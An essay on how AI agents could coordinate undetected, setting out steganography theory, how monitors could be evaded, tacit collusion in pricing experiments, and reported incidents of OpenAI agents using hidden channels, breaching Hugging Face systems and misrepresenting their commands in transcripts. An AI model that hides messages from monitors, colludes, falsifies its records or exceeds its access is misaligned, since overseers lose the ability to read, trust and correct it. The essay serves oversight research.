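# How much steganography matters among the ways AI systems could coordinate undetected

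## What undetected coordination is and the routes to it

Undetected coordination between AI systems happens when two or more of them fit their actions to one another and the people responsible for them do not notice. The systems in question are mostly agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of earlier steps and can communicate with other agents. Developers run agents in numbers that no staff could watch one by one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a set of experiments in July 2026 for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates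 AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lying with Truths* that research on how AI agents might conspire has concentrated on secret channels and steganography. Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, the cover message, so that an observer does not notice it. But agents can also write in plain words where nobody looks, or act alike without exchanging any message. How much steganography matters depends on how it compares with those other routes.

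### The basic terms

Coordination means that two or more agents act so that each one's choice fits the others'. Most of it is harmless and wanted, such as when two agents divide a programming job so that neither overwrites the other's files.

Collusion is coordination that serves the agents' task or goal against the wishes of those responsible for them. Published definitions differ slightly. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, include any coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. *Hidden in Plain Text*, a paper on how steganography might emerge between language models, requires the coordination to be covert and to disadvantage other agents. Under this narrower definition, agents that rigged a test while openly logging their actions would not be colluding. The broader definition is more useful here because much of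 what follows concerns agents that made little effort to hide. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. Motwani and colleagues point out that collusion can arise simply because training rewarded the wrong behavior and agents earned more reward by working together.

A monitor is a person or model that reviews what agents write or do and flags what looks wrong. Some monitors see only the messages between agents, while others can also inspect the agents' internal states. Monitors usually read the transcript, the record of an agent's run, which includes its messages, its tool calls (the commands it issues to a browser or terminal) and, if the developer keeps it, its chain of thought. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and it can be very frank. When one agent in the July experiments found a place where other agents were leaving messages,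 it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its chain of thought.

### Hidden channels and hidden content

Writers in this field often use "hidden" without distinguishing between concealed content and a channel that the overseer doesn't know exists. Motwani and colleagues define secret collusion as communication through "hidden channels" that look like innocuous ones. In their main scenario, the overseer knows about the channel and may be reading everything sent through it, but the content that matters is concealed. An unsanctioned channel, meaning a means of communication that the developer did not intend or permit, can instead be unknown to the overseer, even if every message in it is in plain English.

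Whether the overseer knows about the channel is separate from whether they could understand the content, and all four combinations occur in everyday life.

| | Overseer could understand the content | Overseer could not understand the content |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer knows the channel** | Two employees plan a theft over the company's own email, in plain words | A contractor passes a secret to an accomplice through the exact amount on a bill |
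| **Overseer does not know the channel** | Pupils pass plainly written notes under the desks | Two spies leave notes in cipher in a hollow tree |

The example of the bill comes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to stop a program that handles confidential data from leaking it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) takes up the example. The customer has to let the bill through so that the contractor gets paid, but can check only that the amount looks roughly right, so the last few digits can carry a message.

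Each cell has a counterpart among AI agents. The typical example of a known channel with readable content is messaging within a team of agents that the developer set up. Most agents in training and evaluation at OpenAI are supposed to work alone, but the company allows some to delegate tasks to and exchange messages with other agents. If such a team colluded in plain words, the evidence would be in the company's own logs.

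Images are an example of a known channel that can carry hidden content. Researchers on a Singapore AI safety fellowship asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide short texts in ordinary-looking pictures, according to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026). In one night landscape, the model placed the stars so that their positions spelled out a sentence. Other models recovered most of the messages from the pictures without a key. Because the researchers had told the models to hide or look for texts, the experiment tested whether they could do this, not whether they would do it unprompted.

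The message board of July 2026 was an unknown channel with readable content. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found they could leave text in a shared store of software packages, and within a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. The messages were in English, though terse and full of technical shorthand.

*OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's own adversarial tests in which the channel was unknown and an outsider could not follow its content. Two agents in separate virtual machines, with no network link or shared files, exchanged secrets through small differences in the speed of a shared processor. An overseer would have had to suspect the processor, measure it, and work out what the fast and slow readings meant. Again, the testers had asked the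 agents to communicate covertly, and in most tests of this kind they pointed the agents at the channel or supplied the protocol.

The borders between the cells are not sharp. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) gives the example of a procurement platform on which agents from competing suppliers submit bids. A shared convention about the phrasing of the bids, their timing or the order of queries can carry the few bits of information that a cartel needs, while each bid looks proper on its own. The platform's operators know about the bids, but whether they know that timing can serve as a channel depends on whether anyone has thought to examine it.

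Encryption hides what a message says, but steganography also hides that there is a message. A monitor that finds encrypted text in a conversation about travel bookings can flag it without being able to read it. With steganography, the whole exchange looks like an ordinary conversation about travel bookings, so the monitor sees no reason to flag it.

### What it takes to catch an exchange

For anyone to catch agents colluding through messages, four things have to happen. The exchange must leave a record, somebody must read the record, the reader must understand it, and somebody must act on what the reader found. This chain is a device for sorting cases and does not come from the literature; real investigations run less tidily. It can be put as a product,

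P(caught) = P(recorded) × P(read) × P(understood) × P(acted on),

where each factor is the chance of that step given that the steps before it succeeded. If any factor is close to zero, so is the whole. The routes to undetected coordination differ in which factor they push down.

**Recording** fails when the channel is outside everything the developer logs. For example, agents that signal through a shared processor produce no network traffic for a monitor to inspect. But unsanctioned channels can still leave records. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages to a public German wiki over six weeks. The wiki was outside the company's view, but anyone could read it, and an agent normally has to make a tool call to post, which should appear in its transcript. Records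 can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had in places made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small in scale.

**Reading** fails when nobody opens the text, so agents that write plainly can go undetected without any skill. The agents' messages on the July board could be read without decoding, and the first dates from the evening of July 8. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company detected suspicious internal activity on July 19, eleven days after the first message.

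**Understanding** is the only link that steganography weakens. The message is recorded and a monitor reads it, but sees only the cover. Other things can weaken this link too. Wijk and colleagues used a model to sort the board's messages by purpose, and report that it was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, even though those messages were in English. Hu and colleagues built a team of agents that misleads its readers using only true statements, selected and ordered to suggest a false conclusion, so a monitor could understand every post and still miss the plan.

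**Acting** fails when nobody responds to an alert or the response does not go far enough. An earlier message board had appeared inside OpenAI in May. OpenAI found it and shut it down, but within days the agents had another way to communicate, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI测试中AI模型自发形成黑客群并入侵Hugging Face作弊* (2026), which draws on a talk by two OpenAI researchers. The shutdown was not enough because the agents were still able to make another board.

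Tacit coordination does not fit the chain, because there is no message to record, read or understand. Agents can make matching choices because they were trained similarly, because they settle on a focal point (an option that each expects the others to pick), or because they react to one another's visible moves. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and others in which simple learning programs came to collude without an explicit channel between them. An overseer can then examine only the actions and their results, and each agent's actions may look reasonable on their own.

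How much a hidden code helps colluding agents depends on the other steps in detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of exchanges leave a record, that a monitor reads 5% of those records, that it understands 90% of plain messages but only 10% of encoded ones, and that somebody acts on 80% of what it flags. A plain exchange then gets caught about 3.2% of the time and an encoded one about 0.4%. If the monitor reads every record, the figures become 65% and 7%. Encoding cuts the risk by a factor of nine in both cases, but that is a drop of less than 3 percentage points when the monitor reads 5% of records and 58 points when it reads them all. These figures treat each exchange separately, so they understate the risk to a conspiracy that needs thousands of plain messages, any of which the monitor could catch.

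### Two views of how much hidden messages matter

Motwani and colleagues see hidden encoding as the central barrier to oversight, because a developer can log and read every message, answer every alert and still miss a well-made hidden message. They argue that monitoring communications cannot solve the problem by itself, and that rewording each message before it reaches the recipient is not a sufficient defence either. Schroeder de Witt, a co-author of that paper, has since put the case more strongly. When engineers cannot eliminate a covert channel, they usually limit how much information it can carry. He replies that agents with a shared sense of what matters can use the remaining capacity to send the most damaging fact available, such as whether a named person has a particular diagnosis, and that a single bit may be enough. He relies on security proofs that some hidden messages are undetectable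 in practice, under strong assumptions about what the sender and receiver share. He also expects the problem to get harder, because the skills that make an agent useful, including planning and software engineering, also help it build a covert channel. His note is a conceptual argument with no experiment, and he grants that limiting capacity still works when the harm is spread over many bits of data.

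The other view is that hidden encoding is secondary, because agents have easier ways to coordinate. Chu's survey supports the premise of this view more than its conclusion. Chu writes that covert coordination "does not require steganographic encoding", but also warns that steganography undermines rules that assume people can read what agents write. Hu and colleagues go further and call manipulation through public channels the "more insidious" threat. Their colluding agents plan the campaign among themselves in ordinary language, so a monitor could catch them by reading those discussions, but not from the published posts alone. The best support for this view comes from the incidents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) counts at least five places besides the main board where the agents of July 2026 communicated, and judges that they "were really not trying very hard to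 be sneaky". But she adds that they could probably have covered their tracks easily if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer, which is closer to the first view.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how closely anyone is watching, and a small model in Motwani and colleagues' paper makes this visible. They split an agent's payoff J into a main goal g, such as the return on a portfolio, and side conditions h, such as not committing fraud. The agents can behave normally (f), collude openly (f_c) or collude secretly (f_sc). Collusion of either sort serves the main goal better, so g(f_sc) = g(f_c) > g(f). Only open collusion gets punished, so h(f_sc) = h(f) > h(f_c). Adding the two parts, secret collusion beats both alternatives. (The paper also ranks normal behaviour above open collusion, which holds only if the punishment outweighs the gain.)

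In this model, the only advantage of secret collusion over open collusion is that it avoids punishment. If nobody reads the messages, there is no punishment, so h(f_c) equals h(f) and open collusion works as well as secret collusion without the effort of encoding anything. Reading the messages more closely restores the punishment and gives the agents a reason to hide again.

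## What theory says about hidden messages

Cryptographers have long asked whether messages can be hidden from a reader who misses nothing, a question they first posed about human correspondents. Their definitions and proofs underlie the view that reading messages cannot by itself solve the problem of hidden communication.

### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out the standard version of the problem in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through messages that the warden reads, and he will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a cipher or a code. So they need to hide the plan in messages that look ordinary.

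A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also changes them. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) gives the example of postal censors in the Second World War. They crossed out anything that looked sensitive, such as long strings of digits, and often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case one carried a message. Most of the theory concerns the passive warden.

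Schroeder de Witt applies the problem to AI in a talk, *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*. The prisoners become agents with a joint task, and the warden becomes an overseer who reads their conversation.

### Security as a statistical distance

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a hypothesis test. The warden holds a text and has to decide whether it came from C, the distribution of ordinary messages, or from S, the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. (A distribution here is a list of all possible texts with the probability of each.) Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two:

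D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) · log₂ [C(x) / S(x)], summed over all texts x.

For each possible text, the formula divides the text's probability in ordinary traffic by its probability in traffic with hidden messages, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. It then averages the logarithms over ordinary traffic. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the average. The scheme is then perfectly secure, and no test, statistical or human, can do better than guessing. If the average is small but above zero, the warden's best test is only slightly better than guessing.

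A slight statistical difference can be enough for a warden who collects many messages, because relative entropy adds up over independent messages. Suppose an agent ordinarily signs half its messages "Regards" and half "Best wishes", and that its code shifts the split to 60% "Regards" and 40% "Best wishes". The relative entropy is about 0.03 bits per message, so the warden learns almost nothing from a single sign-off. But a warden who collects 100 sign-offs and flags any agent with 55 or more "Regards" would catch about 87% of such senders, while wrongly flagging about 18% of innocent agents. Agents that need thousands of messages to conspire therefore need a code with a relative entropy very close to zero. If the code is perfectly secure, the relative entropy is zero, and collecting more messages doesn't help the warden.

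### A warden with limited computing power

Cachin's bounds hold against a warden with unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn asked for less, namely that no warden with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the difference. They define this through a game that gives the warden every advantage except the key. He knows the method and the history of the conversation, he can look at as many ordinary messages as he likes, and he even chooses the secrets that Alice is to hide. He then faces a box that either hides those secrets in text or ignores them and produces ordinary text, and he has to say which. His advantage is

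Adv = | P(he answers "hidden" when it is hidden) − P(he answers "hidden" when it is ordinary) |.

A scheme is secure if no such warden can tell messages with hidden content from ordinary ones more than negligibly better than chance. Against a secure scheme, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages will also flag about 1% of those with hidden content. Reading every transcript instead of a sample would produce more flags, but a flagged message would still be about as likely as any other to contain hidden content.

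The scheme they prove secure is simple, and they credit the idea to earlier work. Alice and Bob share a key that, together with a suitable function, turns any passage of text into a 0 or a 1 in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. Alice drafts something she might ordinarily say next. If the draft gives the bit she wants to send, she sends it. Otherwise she drafts again. This takes two drafts per bit on average. The warden sees only passages that Alice could well have written without a hidden message. Capacity is low because each passage carries a single bit.

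The proof depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. The journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) showed that secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples of ordinary communication. The theorem also covers channels other than text, including timing, because a "document" in the model can be a disk access or an extra half-second pause between words.

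### Perfect security with generative models

For years, the known methods with perfect security worked only for simple cover messages. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin showed that such methods could carry messages at a useful rate if the cover's symbols are independent of one another. In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, Ryabko and Ryabko (2008) extended perfect security to covers in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and showed that some assumptions about the source of the cover are unavoidable. Natural language fits neither model well, and nobody could write down its distribution.

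Language models changed this, because a model computes an explicit probability for every candidate next word. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that perfect security is possible for any cover distribution that sender and receiver know. Their method uses a coupling, a way of pairing two distributions so that both keep their original probabilities.

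A toy case shows the idea. Suppose a model continues "The weather is" with "fine" half of the time, "good" a quarter of the time and "great" a quarter of the time. Alice first encrypts her message, so that its bits look like coin tosses. She then picks the word by this table:

| Next two encrypted bits | Word |
|---|---|
| 00 or 01 | fine |
| 10 | good |
| 11 | great |

Each pair of bits comes up a quarter of the time, so "fine" still appears half the time and the other two words a quarter each. The warden sees exactly the frequencies he would see without a message. Bob learns two bits if he reads "good" or "great", but only one if he reads "fine", and Alice then has to send the other bit with a later word. On average, she sends 1.5 bits per word.

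The paper proves that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. Such a method carries as much information as possible if and only if its coupling has the lowest entropy, or least leftover randomness, of all those available. Finding that coupling is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of its entropy.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method by hiding random 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019), a speech model and an image model. The measured distance between outputs with and without a message was no larger than the computer's rounding error. For three older methods, it was generally many orders of magnitude larger. In its most thorough setting, the new method also hid more of the message in each token (the unit, such as a word fragment, that a model produces in one step) than the older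 methods did on text, speech and images. That setting took roughly ten times as long as running the model itself.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) accepts that the method is perfectly secure but questions its practicality, because it makes some decoding errors and needs more computation as the vocabulary grows. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report fewer than one error per million bits at their chosen setting, so the computation looks like the more serious problem. It slows the method down but doesn't help a warden detect the messages.

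### How much a cover text can carry

The 1.5 bits in the weather example are also the most that any perfectly secure method could send with that word. The entropy of a distribution measures how much free choice it contains:

H(C) = −Σ C(x) · log₂ C(x) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits.

A text cannot carry more information than its entropy, and perfect security requires a text with a hidden message to have the same entropy as one without. Each hidden bit replaces one bit of choice that would otherwise be random. Ryabko and Ryabko showed that, for the sources they studied, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches this limit as the blocks of text get longer.

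Suppose an agent writes a 60-word status report with 1.5 bits of entropy per word. The report can hide up to 90 bits, or 11 characters at 8 bits each. If the agent can answer only yes or no, and normally says yes 99% of the time, each answer has about 0.08 bits of entropy, so hiding a single bit takes about a dozen answers. If the agent always says yes, its answers can't carry any hidden information.

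The covers that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used vary just as widely in entropy. Random noise with 40 equally likely values has 5.32 bits of entropy per token, so an 80-bit message needs at least 16 tokens. Their speech model had only 0.35 bits per token, so the same message needs at least about 230. But at the standard rate of 24,000 tokens per second, that is about a hundredth of a second of audio.

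A developer can limit how much information agents can hide in their messages by making them communicate through short forms with fixed fields. Even a short form can carry a one-bit signal such as "start now". Forms also make the agents less useful, since agents need much of the choice in what they write for legitimate work. In his talk, Schroeder de Witt says he expects that developers can reduce the entropy of agents' channels but probably cannot eliminate the risk while keeping the channels useful.

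### What the proofs assume

The security proofs assume that Alice and Bob meet certain conditions, which are harder to meet for two agents running on a developer's servers.

Alice and Bob share a secret key that the warden lacks. Perfect security generally requires a key as long as the message, and they can use it only once. Von Ahn and Hopper (2004) note in *Public Key Steganography* that without a shared secret, security against an unlimited warden is impossible. But they show that if the warden has limited computing power, two parties who have never met can agree on a key inside an innocent-looking conversation, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Two copies of one model start with the same weights (the numbers set by training), but the developer has those too, and could in principle derive any key that the copies derive from their weights or from a common prompt. A key that an agent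 makes up during a run is safer, but it has to be stored in the agent's context or files, where a developer who keeps full records could find it.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also assume that everyone, including the warden, knows the cover distribution exactly. They call this "often unrealistic", since what counts as normal content shifts with time and context. These shifts also make the warden's job harder. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's sender need only be able to draw samples of ordinary communication, but the samples must be perfect and independent of one another, and the sender must be able to rewind and draw again. They warn that a human sender may not manage this and that a real warden would exploit the flaw. For an AI agent, the ordinary message is the one it would have written if it had no secret to pass on. In a long dialogue, the agent must therefore imitate a copy of itself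 that knows nothing of the earlier secret exchange, as Schroeder de Witt points out in his talk.

The sender also has to control the sampling. In the formal model, Alice has a source of randomness that the warden cannot see. A deployed language model only computes the probability of each possible next word, and the developer's software draws the word. A developer who recorded the random numbers could rerun the model and check that the draw should have produced each word. This would expose tampering with the draw, but not a model that shifts its own probabilities towards the word that encodes its message, because the rerun would show the same shift. The sender also needs other skills, which Motwani and colleagues list as simulating the next-word probabilities, storing long keys and computing an approximate coupling. Tests are needed to show whether models have these skills.

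Finally, the text has to reach Bob unchanged. If the warden replaces "good" with "fine" in the weather example, Bob recovers the wrong bits. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that hiding can survive an active warden if the rules limit how much he may disrupt the traffic, and gave a method for doing so. A warden with no such limit can always stop hidden messages by blocking all traffic. Rewording each message falls between these two cases, and Motwani and colleagues argue that it still leaves room for a code in the choice of what to say.

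### Measuring hidden content by its effect

Like the sender, the auditor has trouble knowing the cover distribution. To describe a model's innocent reasoning, she needs samples of it, but to collect them she must already know which reasoning is innocent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) avoid this circularity by asking who benefits from a text instead of whether it looks odd.

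They compare two agents. The receiver may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that does not. Both attempt the same task, once with the suspicious text Z and once without it, and the auditor scores them by some utility U, such as the share of correct answers. The usable information in Z is the improvement that it brings:

I_rec = U_rec(with Z) − U_rec(without Z), and likewise I_sen for the sentinel.

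The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements, and dividing by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised version:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen, and Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

If Z helps the receiver, a normalised gap of 0 means Z helps the sentinel just as much, and a gap of 1 means only the receiver can use Z.

In one experiment, a model tracks a coin through a series of flips. Anwar and colleagues trained it to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. This coded reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from the same text, so the normalised gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. With a sentinel trained on no code words, the gap rose to 0.92. Here the model was sending messages to itself, but the same formula applies to two separate agents.

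The approach can in principle expose even a perfectly secure message, because a message is useful to the receiver only if it changes what the receiver does. It also distinguishes a private code from a hint that anyone can use. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to describe English loan applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone, without naming their nationality. They found no positive gap, because the untrained model could use the tone equally well.

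The method works only if the auditor can intercept and replay the text, observe the response without letting it do harm, and see the effect within the test. An instruction to act next month would produce no gap during the test. The auditor must also choose the right task. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words of some reasoning but left its numbers alone, the gap was near zero for answering the original questions but large for spotting remarks about being under evaluation. An auditor who tested only the answers would have missed the code. The replay must also give the receiver any key it held at the time, or the receiver will do no better than the sentinel. The evidence so far comes from ciphers and code words that the researchers supplied or trained into the models, because they judged that current models have only "nascent" steganographic abilities.

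### Whether reading can ever suffice

The case against relying on monitors that read messages has a simple form:

1. There are codes that no reader of the messages can detect.
2. Capable agents could use them.
3. So reading the messages can never suffice.

Undetectable codes provably exist under certain assumptions. For a warden with limited computing power, the proof also assumes that one-way functions exist. For a warden with unlimited computing power, it relies on no unproven mathematics, but it requires a long shared key and exact knowledge of the cover distribution. These conditions are strong, but if they hold, the warden could not detect the code by finding a better way to read the messages.

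Whether capable agents could use such codes depends on the particular systems, and no theorem establishes that they could. Experimenters can test the proofs' requirements one at a time. An agent may not have to meet them all unaided, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have published their software, and an agent with a terminal could run something similar. In his talk, Schroeder de Witt judged that the models of the time were unlikely to sustain provably secure schemes without such tools, and he recommended restricting access to the tools. Running the software would normally leave a tool call in the transcript, however well the message itself was hidden. The proofs don't address whether agents would want to do any of this.

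The conclusion follows if "suffice" means "guarantee", because reading the messages cannot rule out hidden content when agents can use a perfectly secure code. But Simmons's warden sees only the letters, while a developer may also have the agents' chain of thought, tool calls and files, and may be able to rerun the agents. The theorems' security guarantees do not hold if the warden can find the key, so agents would also have to hide their preparations for using the code, or make them where nobody keeps a record.

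How often reading messages catches collusion depends on how many colluding agents use a good code. That is an empirical question, so the theorems don't imply that reading seldom works. The agents on the July 2026 message board wrote in English, so anyone who opened their messages could have understood them, even though perfect codes exist.

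## Coordination without any messages

Even a monitor that could break every code would miss tacit coordination, which needs no messages.

### Focal points

The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. People pick those numbers because they expect the other player to notice them too, although the rules don't favour any number.

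Copies of one model have a further advantage, because they lean towards the same options even if neither thinks about the other. Suppose that a model chooses among three options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two copies that choose independently match with probability

P(match) = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

Two agents that choose uniformly match only 33% of the time. A stranger with different leanings can do even worse. If the second agent has the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the pair matches 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 18% of the time. More generally, for two models with probabilities p and q,

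Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ ½ (Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²),

because (pᵢ − qᵢ)² is never negative. A mixed pair therefore never matches more often than the average of the two same-model pairs.

If each copy realises that it faces a copy and picks the option it knows it favours, they match every time. Without that step, copies that match 54% of the time on one choice match on ten independent choices in a row only 0.2% of the time.

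Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The tasks were to pick any answer, to guess what a partner would pick, or to try to coordinate. The main score was based on the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, as in the calculation above. When told only to pick, the models matched one another more often than people did. That lead shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people then did clearly better. This suggests that much of the models' agreement comes from shared habits, while people adjust their choices when trying to match.

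Models from the same family matched substantially more often than mixed groups. Extra reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. That rule produces a match only if both agents see the list in the same order.

### When firms can keep prices high without an agreement

Agents that meet repeatedly can keep to an arrangement even when each could gain in the short term by breaking it, because each expects the others to retaliate later. When firms keep prices high in this way without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

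In the simplest model, n firms sell the same product and every buyer chooses the cheapest. If all the firms charge the monopoly price, each earns M/n per period, where M is the total monopoly profit. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and earns almost M, but only once. The other firms then sell at cost forever, so no firm makes a profit again. Economists call this punishment a grim trigger.

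Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient firm has a high one. The two options are worth:

- Keeping the price high: M/n · (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n) / (1 − δ)
- Undercutting: M

Keeping the price high is at least as good if (M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor δ is at least one half. Three firms need two thirds, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Each extra firm makes collusion harder, because every firm's share of the profit shrinks while the one-time profit from undercutting stays the same.

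The condition does not include messages, but each firm must be able to notice when another cuts its price, and it must expect punishment if it cuts its own. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related model in which two sellers can differ in patience and in access to market data. Either difference makes collusion harder to sustain. The less patient seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller with poor data cannot reliably spot a price cut, so its threat to punish one is weak.

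The theory shows that many outcomes could last, including full competition. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't predict which of them a particular learning process will reach. Finding that out requires experiments.

### What pricing agents have done

In the standard early demonstration, a 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, two programs competing in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. They also learned to answer a price cut with lower prices, which then rose gradually over several periods. But the programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so economists doubted that the result mattered in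 practice.

Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself notes for the next turn. Each was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest collusion or reveal that the rival was a machine.

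Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated the aim of long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first prompt expressed more worry about price wars in their notes, which helps explain the high prices. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

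Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in this market. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92. They scored collusion by profit:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A score of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means full collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three, and GPT-5 scored 0.56 and 0.27. Five of the six open models, all much smaller, scored below zero with two sellers, which means they earned less than they would have under ordinary competition. The three-seller scores come from six runs per model and vary a good deal between runs, so the ranking among the top models is uncertain.

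Keppo and colleagues varied the selling agents instead of the market. Most of the agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers set each agent's patience by telling it the time horizon over which to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
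| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The effect of patience and the decline from three sellers to five both fit the theory. The rise from two sellers to three looks odd, but it may come partly from the measure. In Lee and Park's market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three, so the same degree of collusion raises prices by a larger percentage with three. Five sellers is not a general limit. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms choosing how much to produce kept prices above the competitive level in three separate runs, mainly because the largest of them held back output.

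Bichler and colleagues used a harsher test, the market from the derivation above, in which the cheapest seller makes every sale. When they paired seven conventional learning programs in every combination, the programs mostly competed. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that left out one unusual algorithm had ended near the competitive price. Language models that read the raw price history and set a new price every period kept prices high. But when the models worked from a summary of past results and chose a spread of prices to use for the next 25 periods, they drifted towards competition. An auditor who looked only at the model and its prompt could therefore miss what determines whether prices stay high.

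A recent pilot suggests that newer models still behave this way. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) wanted to test whether collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents would continue after its cause was removed, and tried Fish and colleagues' prompts. He dropped the pricing market because fresh agents did not price competitively by default, so there was no competitive baseline for them to return to.

These experiments show that agents can coordinate through visible acts alone. They are weaker evidence that agents would do so against the wishes of the people responsible for them, because the agents were following instructions to maximise profit, and the high prices benefit the firms that deployed them at customers' expense.

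The coordination was sometimes visible to someone who could read the agents' reasoning. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring chain of thought cannot serve as a standalone safeguard, but they measured how well the stated reasoning matched the behaviour. The Claude models' stated intentions closely matched what they did, so when they wrote about cooperating on price, they priced accordingly. Lee and Park accept that a regulator could identify coordination from that reasoning, though no inconsistency between reasoning and behaviour would have prompted the regulator to look. A monitor that reads reasoning as well as messages therefore has some chance of catching tacit collusion, at least with models that write as openly as these did.

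### How models come to share dispositions

Two copies of a model share leanings because they have the same weights, and related models share much of their training. Cloud et al. (2025) described a less obvious way for a leaning to spread, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student model, which never sees the instruction about cats, then trains on the remaining answers, so someone who read all its training data would find only numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat far more often than it did before training.

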